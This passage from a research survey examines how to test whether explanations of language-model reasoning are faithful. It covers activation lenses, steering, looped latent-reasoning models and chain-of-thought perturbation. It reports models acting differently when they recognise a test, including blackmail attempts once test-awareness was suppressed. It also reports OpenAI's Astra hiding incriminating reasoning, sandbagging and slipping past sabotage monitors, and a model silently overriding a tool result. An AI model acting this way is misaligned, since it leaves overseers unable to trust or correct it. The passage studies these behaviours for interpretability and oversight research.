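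Independent checks support some of the descriptions. In one case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. When the researchers traced which internal features contributed to the output, they found the model drew on both numbers, but more on its own.

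They also reversed the usual experiment by changing the model's activations and checking whether the descriptions changed to match. On all six sets of test questions, pushing the activations towards the idea of being tested made the descriptions mention testing more often, and pushing them away from it made the descriptions mention it less often. The descriptions evidently respond to what is in the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses everything they mention.

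### Reading and swapping single concepts

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, took a different approach to putting activations into words. *A global workspace in language models*, Anthropic's short July 2026 introduction to the work, compares the concepts they studied to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activations at one layer carries through to the final layer. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of an earlier token t and the same or a later token t′:

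J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_layer(t)

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts. The averaging picks out concepts the model could talk about if the occasion arose, not only the words it is about to write.

The lens can show intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49.

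To test whether the model uses an unspoken step, the researchers swap two concepts by measuring how strongly each concept's direction is present in the activation and exchanging the two amounts. They leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

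Swapping the intermediate concept (here, the animal) took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the animal to work out the number of legs. The animal swaps could also have worked if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", because swapping the animals would then have swapped the answers too. But in that case, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

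The same swap of France for China changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across 16 types of question, swaps of this kind succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Either would be a problem for a speed test on arithmetic, where researchers would mostly want to steer with numbers.

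A concept can also be readable in the activations without affecting how the model does the task. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The explanation "the model has recognised the language as Spanish" would be true of both runs, but the representation that the lens reads affected the output in only one.

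The share of an activation's variance that a concept accounts for is also a poor guide to its influence. For 90 questions with an unspoken step, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of the step by averaging activations. They split it into a part made from a few lens directions, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions fixed. An autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance could therefore still miss the part that most affects the answer.

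The researchers also suppressed concepts by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token from a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step dropped almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment were hardly affected. On GSM8K school math questions, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written text held the intermediate results instead. If so, steering a step in the activations may have little effect once the model has written that step down, because the model can reread it.

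Suppressing particular concepts can test an explanation more directly. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario, and it often wrote that the situation was a test, which might explain why it refused. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its restraint, but it still refused in the other 167 runs.

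The main results do not include how long the model took to answer. The closest measurement is the depth at which a swap takes effect, but an earlier effect does not save computation, because a standard language model runs all its layers for every token. Only a looped model, which can stop after fewer passes, could finish sooner because an intermediate step appeared earlier. In a standard model, a researcher could still use depth as a rough measure of speed within a single token. They could check whether steering with "21" makes "49" appear in the lens at an earlier layer, and whether steering with a useful number from another method does not.

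### Steering an answer the model already has

Some models appear to have their answer before they write any reasoning. Researchers tested this on Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, with four sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On three of the sets, the probe scored above 0.9 at some layer (0.5 is chance). The exception was a set of logical deductions, where the model may have needed its written steps.

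A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also used the probe to steer the model. They chose questions the model had answered correctly and added the probe's direction to its activations to push it towards the opposite answer. Stronger pushes changed the final answer more often, until the text became too incoherent to grade.

They then looked at the model's responses to questions about sport under the strongest steering. Of 69 responses, 34 gave true facts followed by a conclusion that contradicted them. For example, the model wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, then judged it plausible that he had thrown one. Another 31 supported the new answer with false claims. For example, the model wrote that De'Aaron Fox is a basketball player and that the bicycle kick is a common goal in basketball, then concluded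 that he could plausibly have scored one.

In the second group, the answer seems to have shaped the reasoning, although the text reads as if the reasoning led to the answer. Alternatively, steering may have corrupted the model's knowledge of sport, and the model then reasoned normally from the corrupted facts. The researchers consider this less likely, because making an implausible sentence plausible requires assigning the athlete and the action to the same sport, and the responses used many different sports. But steering can easily change more than intended, so their experiment doesn't rule out this explanation.

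A speed test would measure little here, because the examples in the prompt led the model to write two facts and a conclusion each time, and any pause during that reasoning would probably come too late.

### One vector with four effects

Most of these methods assume that a direction has a fixed meaning and that adding more of it strengthens the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this assumption by training a single vector that steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one.

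Suppose a researcher turns an explanation into a direction, tries it at four strengths, and finds that the model speeds up at only one. Hewitt's result raises the possibility that the direction did something else entirely at that strength, such as making the model terse, so the researcher can't assume that the other strengths were just too weak or too strong. Combining directions could cause a similar problem. Vitenko averaged differences from 35 points in a solution, and the average may not have represented what they had in common.

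One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas researchers usually obtain directions by averaging real activations. Hewitt replies that averages in such high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes the trained vectors. The experiments show that such vectors exist, not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave simply. A researcher can reduce the risk by choosing the strength in advance on other problems and reporting the results at neighbouring strengths. If the speed-up changes smoothly with strength and the text stays similar, a sudden change of meaning is less likely.

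### Faster runs that explain no solution

Steering can also shorten a run by changing a general habit of the model. Vauban's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reasoning in LLMs* summarises a February 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues that compared the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a related reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained an add-on that uses separate features to approximate part of the difference between the two models. About 8% of these features were related to reasoning. Removing the hesitation features, 2.4% of the total, halved response length without lowering accuracy.

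"The model is hesitating" could be an accurate description of those features, and steering based on it makes the model twice as fast. But the description would fit a model that was factoring just as well as one that was completing the square. A steering direction made from any explanation could also work partly by reducing hesitation, so the researcher should check whether it reduces hesitation on unrelated problems too.

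Models in the Gemma 4 family sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they have to list many facts. Researchers reduced these failures by changing a small number of the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training. In the larger models, many of the remaining failures were loops in which the model kept correcting itself over facts it couldn't recall, and the edit could not supply those facts. Another team trained an early version of the small model LFM2.5-2.6B to avoid loops, which cut their frequency on hard math and programming problems from 10.2% to 1.4% and improved the model's scores.

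A model stuck in a loop may never reach the reference result, so preventing the loop could produce a very large gain in a speed test. That gain would show that looping was an obstacle, but not how the model solves a problem when it doesn't loop. The researcher can therefore count how many copies loop in each group and check whether the explanation still beats the decoy on problems where none do.

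*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the related concern that a model that reads and edits another network's weights may improve a benchmark score by trying many edits rather than by understanding the network. Likewise, if a researcher tries 50 descriptions and keeps the one that speeds the model up most, that description may just be the best at suppressing checks.

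### Descriptions that researchers can check by running the model

De Schamphelaere and colleagues offer a partial answer to the doubts about autoencoders. They trained a model that receives a direction and writes an example of text that activates it, instead of a description. They call such models maximally activating example models. For a direction to do with dogs, the output might be a passage about a dog. Anyone can check the example by giving it to the original model and comparing the resulting activations with the direction. The score is

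s(v, x) = the highest value of cos(v, h) over the tokens of the text x

The cosine is 1 when the direction v and the activation h point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers train the writer on this score, so training requires no human labels and no second model that might develop a code with the writer.

They built one from Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on activations from texts it had not seen. A single example reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best match from a search through 10 million tokens of web text. The examples were about as fluent as the original texts.

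The researchers then tested whether the examples reveal what a direction means. They gave a language model eight examples for each of the 334 concept directions and asked it to pick the concept from ten candidates. The model was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% when it read an autoencoder's descriptions and 85.3% when it read a summary of words from the Jacobian lens. On 119 directions for personality traits and opinions, the examples and the autoencoder's descriptions worked about equally well (83.7% and 85.7%).

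The check only shows that the text activates the direction. Someone still has to infer what several examples have in common, and may get it wrong. Because the score uses only the best token, most of a passage may be irrelevant. The examples can also miss precise details. The researchers planted hidden triggers in the model and had the writer produce examples from the directions that detect them. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", 69% of the examples named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code. Directions that encode the numbers in a half-finished calculation might be just as hard to read.

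The examples also don't answer Hewitt's objection, because the cosine ignores a vector's length and the researchers rescale every direction before the writer receives it. Hewitt's vector would therefore produce the same kind of examples whichever of its four tasks it was steering towards.

A researcher could still use the examples to catch some mistakes before timing anything. If the difference between a description of factoring and a description of completing the square captures the choice of method, examples written from that direction should mostly involve factoring. If they are instead confident statements about many different subjects, the direction probably represents tone, and any speedup it causes would be weak evidence about the model's method.

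## Models that reason or communicate in hidden states

Models that reason in their activations produce no written reasoning to compare with an explanation. But some of them repeat the same block of computation a variable number of times before answering, so steering could make them finish sooner, and researchers can measure their speed by counting the repetitions.

### Reasoning in loops

COCONUT and CODI are training methods for latent reasoning in which the model feeds its last activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. The model does this a set number of times before writing its answer.

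A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two such open models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller one runs its 24 layers up to four times per token, and each pass starts from the previous pass's output. Four passes give it the depth of a 96-layer model, but it stores only 24 layers' worth of parameters. On most benchmarks, the two models matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

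The loops seem to help a model combine facts rather than store more of them. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations without writing out any steps. On the longest expressions, a two-layer model was right 7.5% of the time, and a model that looped its two layers six times was right 78%. When they trained models to memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

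After each loop, Ouro can turn its current state into a provisional answer. A small component called the exit gate also reads the state and gives a probability λ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

C(n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

The model stops at the first loop where C reaches a threshold the researcher sets, or after the fourth loop at the latest. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 after the first three loops. C is then 0.1, 0.37 and about 0.75, so the model stops after three loops if the threshold is 0.5 and after two if it is 0.3.

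The end of a loop is a natural pause point, because the state there is ready to go back into the same layers and already yields an answer. Loops are also a more uniform unit than tokens, because each loop runs the same number of layers regardless of the explanation's style.

### OpenAI's Astra

Recurrent depth became controversial in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used it in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), OpenAI used it for only part of the model. Several experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

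Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth here means how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. Hashim explains that a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. His figure also doesn't show whether the number of loops varies from token to token, and a speed test could measure time by counting loops only if that number varies.

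OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

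OpenAI's overview did not attribute the decrease to recurrent depth, and Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without a chain of thought as their basic ability to predict text improves. Some architectural changes have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) likewise argues that better text prediction reliably lets models do more work without writing it down. If that is right, written reasoning will reveal less of what even ordinary models do, and researchers will increasingly need to test explanations of unwritten steps.

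### Translating messages between agents

Researchers tested translations of hidden states by using them well before current reasoning models existed. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of software agents to play cooperative games in which the agents could exchange messages. Each message was a list of 64 numbers in a code that the agents developed during training, which the researchers called "neuralese". In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding.

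To translate a message, the researchers looked for a human phrase that would lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. They scored a phrase z′ as a translation of a message z by

q(z, z′) = average of D( p(x | z) ‖ p(x | z′) )

Here x is the speaker's situation, and p(x | z) is what a listener should believe about it after receiving z. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers the contexts in which a speaker might use the message. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q. For the driving game, the researchers took their phrases from more than 2,000 messages that pairs of people had exchanged in almost 400 games.

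They then tested the translations in two ways. One was a guessing test, in which a listener received a translated message and picked which of two situations the speaker had been in. A program stood in for the human listener, and it had matched real people's choices 77% of the time on the driving game. It guessed correctly 57% of the time with the belief-matching translations, 50% with random ones, and 77% with messages people had written.

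In the driving test, the researchers replayed one car's moves and messages from a recorded human game and translated the messages for an agent driving the other car.

| Messages the agent received | Average reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random translations | 1.35 | 64% |
| Belief-matching translations | 1.54 | 67% |
| Another agent's untranslated messages | 1.93 | 71% |

The completion rate was 67% with the translations, 64% with random translations, and 71% for two agents using their own code, so most of the success did not depend on translating correctly. Average reward distinguishes the translations better, and by that measure belief matching closed about a third of the gap between random translations and the agents' own code. This is still a rough guide, because the replayed car could not react to the agent, whereas two agents could react to each other.

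Andreas and colleagues also give an example in which the most useful translation is false. A speaker describes a hexagon to a listener, who must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The listener's language has only two words, "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. "Many" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, "large". They chose to match beliefs rather than actions because they wanted people to form true beliefs about the agents.

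They also proved that an accurate translation is useful to some degree. If q is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward by relying on the translation. With D = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. In such a game, a translation that makes the listener lose a lot of reward must therefore be inaccurate. The same inference fails in the speed test because the listener in the proof has no other source for what the speaker knows, whereas the paused model may already have everything the explanation contains.

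### Agents that rely on their own explanations

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, encountered this problem when they tried to make an agent use its own explanations. Their agent moved around a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck with an invented name such as "dax" or "kleeg". It earned a reward for reaching the duck named in its instructions. The names usually stayed the same between trials, but the experimenters shuffled them with 10% probability, so the agent had to remember which duck was where and update its memory.

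The researchers trained a decoder to turn the agent's memory into a message about each duck's location. The message usually matched where the agent went next, but this doesn't show that the agent was using the information in it. When they fed the message back to the agent as an input, the agent almost entirely ignored it, because its memory already held the same information.

They solved this by resetting the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode while keeping the current message. The agent could now recover what it had learned only from the message. They trained it in three ways:

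- to earn as much reward as possible after a reset
- to behave as it would have behaved without the reset
- to rebuild the memory it had lost

To test the result, the researchers reset the memory and inserted a message placing the named duck in a randomly chosen room. When the messages listed all four ducks, all three kinds of training made the agent much more likely to go to that room than feeding the message back alone did. When each message was a sentence about one duck, the effects were weaker. Training on reward still worked best, and training to rebuild the memory had little effect.

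Resetting the memory and keeping the message is very close to the replace version of the speed test. Roy and colleagues mostly measured where the agent went, not how quickly it got there, but one of their experiments comes close to timing it. They shuffled the names before every trial and inserted messages giving the correct locations. Each episode lasted 5,000 steps regardless of how many ducks the agent found, so an agent that went straight to the right duck could complete more trials and get more reward. The agents could use the messages to get reward, and did so most effectively after training on reward.

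The evidence doesn't carry over easily to a language model that hasn't been trained this way. Roy and colleagues' agents followed false messages because they had been trained to rely on messages. This is causal faithfulness, but an agent trained to follow messages would show it even if its own messages were inaccurate. The researchers also trained the decoder on the ducks' true locations rather than on the agent's beliefs, so where the two differed, training didn't encourage the message to match the belief. And because they reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode, the message had to contain everything the agent needed, which Roy and colleagues consider unrealistic for more complex tasks.

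### Watching an answer change from loop to loop

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether Ouro's loops are a faithful reasoning process. They wanted to see whether changing an intermediate state would change the answer, but wrote that "we cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process". Instead, they read out the provisional answer after each loop and checked whether it changed.

Zhu and colleagues asked the model to judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from the website Quora meant the same thing. The answers after two loops matched those after three loops for 55.1% of pairs, and those after four loops for only 36.1%. From the fourth loop on, answers hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model updates its decision as it loops, because a model that had decided at the start would give the same answer throughout. For comparison, a probe could predict the final answers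 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in writing, almost perfectly (a score of 0.99).

This shows that the later loops affect the answer, but not much about how. Two unrelated sets of evenly split guesses on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. Agreement of 36.1% therefore suggests that the model leaned towards one answer after two loops and towards the other after four, which could reflect a general shift rather than a reconsideration of each pair. Zhu and colleagues call the text decoded after each loop a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents, but a provisional "yes" may well be faithful in that sense without giving any reason for the answer.

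The obstacle to manipulating the loops is probably practical rather than fundamental. Zhu and colleagues have released the Ouro models, so other researchers can pause one between loops and change its activations, as they do between the layers of an ordinary model.

### Replacing latent steps

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) intervened on latent reasoning in small models trained with COCONUT and CODI. One task, ProsQA, describes a network of links in words and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The researchers changed a single link so that the other candidate became the right answer, which was possible for 405 of the 500 test questions. They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly switched to the new answer.

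A version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning switched 72.5% of the time. The version trained with COCONUT was more accurate on the original questions but switched only 16.6% of the time, and the CODI version switched 3.8% of the time. COCONUT training replaces written steps with latent ones in stages. Between the second and third stages, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while the switching rate fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, so the model relied less on the links that determine the answer.

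Jin and colleagues also replaced all of a model's latent states with random numbers of the same overall size. In a COCONUT version of Llama with a billion parameters, this changed 4.75% of the answers early in latent training and none by the end. Even an accurate explanation of the latent steps at the end of training couldn't speed the model up, because the model gave the same answers when those states were random. A researcher should therefore run this check before a speed test.

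The effect of replacing latent states depends on the task and on what replaces them. Jin and colleagues trained separate COCONUT models on two versions of the GSM8K school math questions, one where the model chose between two options and one where it produced the number itself. As training went on, random replacement changed fewer answers in the first version but more in the second. In the CODI version of Llama, replacing the latent states with random numbers changed only 1.4% of answers on ProsQA, but setting them to zero changed 36.9%. Zeros may disrupt a model simply because it never encounters them in normal use. Open-ended questions seem safer for a speed test.

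Latent steps can also hold the intermediate results a person would expect. Another team trained a billion-parameter Llama model with CODI to reason in six latent steps and tested it on 1,000 short math problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and each member then recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. When the researchers translated the model's latent vectors into likely words, 8 was prominent among the words for the third vector and 16 among those for the fifth.

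They then overwrote these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had different intermediate results. When they replaced the fifth vector with one for a different value, the model usually continued as before, but it fairly often gave the answer that matched the new value, and did so far more often than with a random vector.

In another experiment, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% when nothing was altered. Vectors borrowed from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. The borrowed vectors shared only those results with the problem, so they acted much like the explanation "the first result is 8 and the second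 is 16". This is encouraging for the replace version of the speed test, although the researchers measured accuracy rather than time and used problems that all had the same structure.

### Running the speed test on a looped model

Suppose a looped model has to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. It could add 4 and 17 and double the sum, or double each number and add the results. Adding 7 then gives 49 either way. A researcher runs the model for four loops, reads out its answer after each one, and records the loop from which the answer stays at 49. Zhu and colleagues have already shown that an answer can be read out after every loop.

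The researcher then runs the model again, pauses it after the first loop and steers it with either the explanation or the decoy. The explanation might be that the model is doubling the sum of 4 and 17, and the decoy that it is doubling them separately. Adding either as text would not work well, because the model would have to run its loops over the new text from the beginning. The researcher has to convert each description into activations, for instance with a natural language autoencoder trained on the looped model, and add these to the state between loops. None of the studies above did this. The state after one loop may also differ from the state after three, so the converter would need to work at the loop where the model is paused.

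Counting loops measures speed only coarsely, because there are at most four. The following invented numbers show how many of 100 problems settle at each loop after a pause at the end of loop 1.

| Answer settles at | No steering | Explanation | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Loop 3 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Loop 4 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Average | 3.10 | 2.70 | 2.85 |

The explanation saves 0.4 loops on average, but the decoy saves 0.25, so 0.15 of the saving depends on describing the right route. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of that size would take about 370 problems in each group. Repeating the same run wouldn't help, because the loops normally give the same result every time, and randomness enters afterward, when the model picks a token.

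A researcher can measure delays in more detail by recording how probable the reference answer is after each loop. Running the model for more loops would not add this detail. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with four loops, and its accuracy falls when it runs for more. The larger reasoning model solved 76.4% of a set of olympiad problems with four loops, 69.2% with six and 39.3% with eight. If a decoy delays the answer beyond the fourth loop, the researcher can't reliably measure by how much.

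A text can make a model stop sooner without helping it find the answer, and a direction added to the state can do the same through the exit gate. In Ouro, the gate computes the probability of stopping from a weighted sum of the activations, so an added direction can raise that probability whatever the direction means. The researcher can use the gate's weights to calculate and remove the part of the direction that has this immediate effect, or ignore the gate and time when the answer settles. Zhu and colleagues also trained the gate to stop when another loop was unlikely to improve the prediction much, so even without an added direction, the stopping point doesn't mark when the model found its answer.

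A faithful explanation may also save fewer loops than its length suggests. Zhu and colleagues proved that an idealised looped model can work out whether two points in a network are connected, using a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the distance between them. Doubling the distance from 8 links to 16 adds about one loop, because the model can join many short paths at once. An explanation that supplied half of a 16-link path would therefore save about one loop, but it might save eight steps in a model that writes out each link. The proof doesn't cover the design of the Ouro models, but a researcher who predicts savings by counting the steps in an explanation could wrongly reject a faithful one.

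The replace version is harder to run because a looped model also runs its loops over every token of the question. A study of CODI found that the model could partly work out the intermediate results, and even the answer, while reading the problem. If the researcher replaces only the state at the last token, some of that work remains in the states at other tokens, and retained progress will look too high.

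### When the number of steps is fixed

COCONUT and CODI models take a fixed number of latent steps, set by their designers. Some looped models could likewise run the same number of loops for every token. Steering can't make such a model finish its latent reasoning sooner, so its stopping time can't be used to test an explanation of that reasoning.

The researcher can still find out when the answer becomes available by cutting the reasoning short. In a study of CODI that did this without any steering, accuracy rose markedly at the fifth latent step and did not improve at the sixth. A speed test could pause the model after the third step, supply the explanation, and check whether the model can now answer correctly after four steps instead of five. This would not save computation in normal use, but it would show whether the explanation made the answer available earlier. The test would fail on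 the COCONUT models whose answers no longer depended on their latent steps, since their answers were available without those steps.

Most practical looped models will probably also write text, as Astra does, so their total computation is the number of loops summed over all the tokens. Counting tokens is enough if every token takes the same number of loops, but not if the number varies. For example, 100 tokens with four loops each take 400 loops, while 150 tokens with two loops each take 300. Counting tokens would make the second run look slower, although it used a quarter less computation. Pachocki said in September that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture, and timing its reasoning would require knowing how many loops each token takes.

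## Other tests of faithfulness and how they are checked

The speed test measures how well a description fits a half-finished run. Researchers have more often tested faithfulness by damaging a model's written reasoning and checking whether its answer changes, using explanations to predict the model's other answers, or tracing an answer and its explanation back to the activations that produced them. They have also begun to check some of these tests on models whose reasoning they partly control, but nobody has yet done this for the speed test.

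### Cutting and altering written steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought in four ways. They cut it short and had the model answer at once, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased the opening, or replaced the whole text with dots. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on questions from eight multiple-choice sets.

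The effect of cutting the reasoning depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, so extra computation alone didn't help. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that the choice of words didn't carry hidden information.

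If cutting the reasoning short doesn't change the model's answer, the answer was probably determined before the reasoning ended. Lanham and colleagues point out that such reasoning can still be faithful.

Cutting or altering the reasoning a model wrote shows whether its answer depends on that text. The speed test can't show this, because the researcher supplies the text. But cutting and altering can't test a description from a natural language autoencoder, or an account the model gives after answering, because neither was part of the run that produced the answer.

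Tests that record only the answer also miss damage that the model repairs. Suppose a researcher deletes the failed factor pairs from a half-solved quadratic. The model tries them again and still answers −4 and 15, so the answer is unchanged, but the token count includes the repeated work. Similarly, in von Recum and colleagues' test with false facts, most models still reached the correct answer but wrote more before reaching it.

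### Flawed reasoning and silent corrections

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) added a check on whether a model's reasoning and answer agree. For 7,186 problems in seven kinds of task, including programming, math and law, they had OpenAI's o3 write a subtly flawed argument for a wrong conclusion. They placed this argument at the start of the reasoning of the model being tested and let that model continue. They counted only cases where the argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached without it.

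To pass, a model must meet two conditions. Its reasoning must support the same conclusion as its answer, both with and without the insertion, unless the model openly justifies a change. The insertion must also change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Twelve open models passed in 50.3% of cases overall, ranging from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. They passed least often on programming (24%) and math (28%), and most often on legal questions (70%). The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion. For example, a model might continue from the flawed argument and then give the right answer without mentioning the change, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction.

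Training seems to matter more than size. The pass rate fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B when developers added reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to training on worked examples. After Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and passing was only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

A silent correction may take no longer than an open one, so timing alone would not reveal it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) illustrates the same weakness with a math problem. It reports that three interventions raised a measure of unfaithfulness from 0.05 to between 0.17 and 0.22, while the written derivation stayed valid and kept the same number of steps.

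Timing can help where RFEval's definition is too strict. A model that reads the inserted argument, points out its error and returns to its original conclusion fails the test because neither its reasoning nor its answer has moved to a different conclusion. It fails even though its written reasoning may accurately describe what it did. The extra tokens in its refutation would show that it had used the argument.

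### Necessary and sufficient steps

A single alteration can also make a useful step look useless if earlier steps already support the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each step twice, with the earlier steps intact and with them damaged. In a summary of the work, Zhao and colleagues explain that some steps lead to the answer only together with earlier steps, while others, such as a second solution that confirms the first, could produce it alone.

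Their "true-thinking score" combines the two measurements. Necessity is the change in the model's confidence in its answer when they slightly alter the numbers in the step and leave the earlier steps intact. Sufficiency is the change when they have also altered the numbers in the earlier steps. The score is the average of the two sizes:

TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose a model checks its solution by a second method. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.93. When the earlier steps are damaged, its confidence is 0.70 with the check intact and 0.20 with it altered. Necessity is therefore 0.02, sufficiency is 0.50, and the score is their average, 0.26. Judged by necessity alone, the check would have counted as unused.

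Many steps score close to zero even in recent models. On a standard set of math problems, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions. The average length of its solutions to math problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of a third. The paper gives it as 66%, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

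A low score doesn't prove that a step is false. A model may work out 42 in its activations and also write "42". Changing the written number then won't affect the answer, even though the step describes the calculation correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe the score, which they developed mainly for math, as a probe and not a definitive verdict. The speed test evaluates a description of a method rather than a single line. It can't identify which sentence of a long explanation the model used, whereas the true-thinking score can be calculated for every step.

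One of their experiments might improve the speed test. They compared activations at high- and low-scoring steps and found a direction that makes a model use a step it would otherwise ignore. They added this direction to steps with altered numbers that a Qwen model had been ignoring. At the most effective layer, this turned 55% of the model's correct answers on one set of competition problems into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random direction. A researcher could add the same direction to both the explanation and the decoy, so that the model is less likely to ignore either. Reversing the direction to make a model disregard a step had a less specific effect. With a Llama model, this succeeded in 54% of cases on one set of problems, but a random direction succeeded in 48%.

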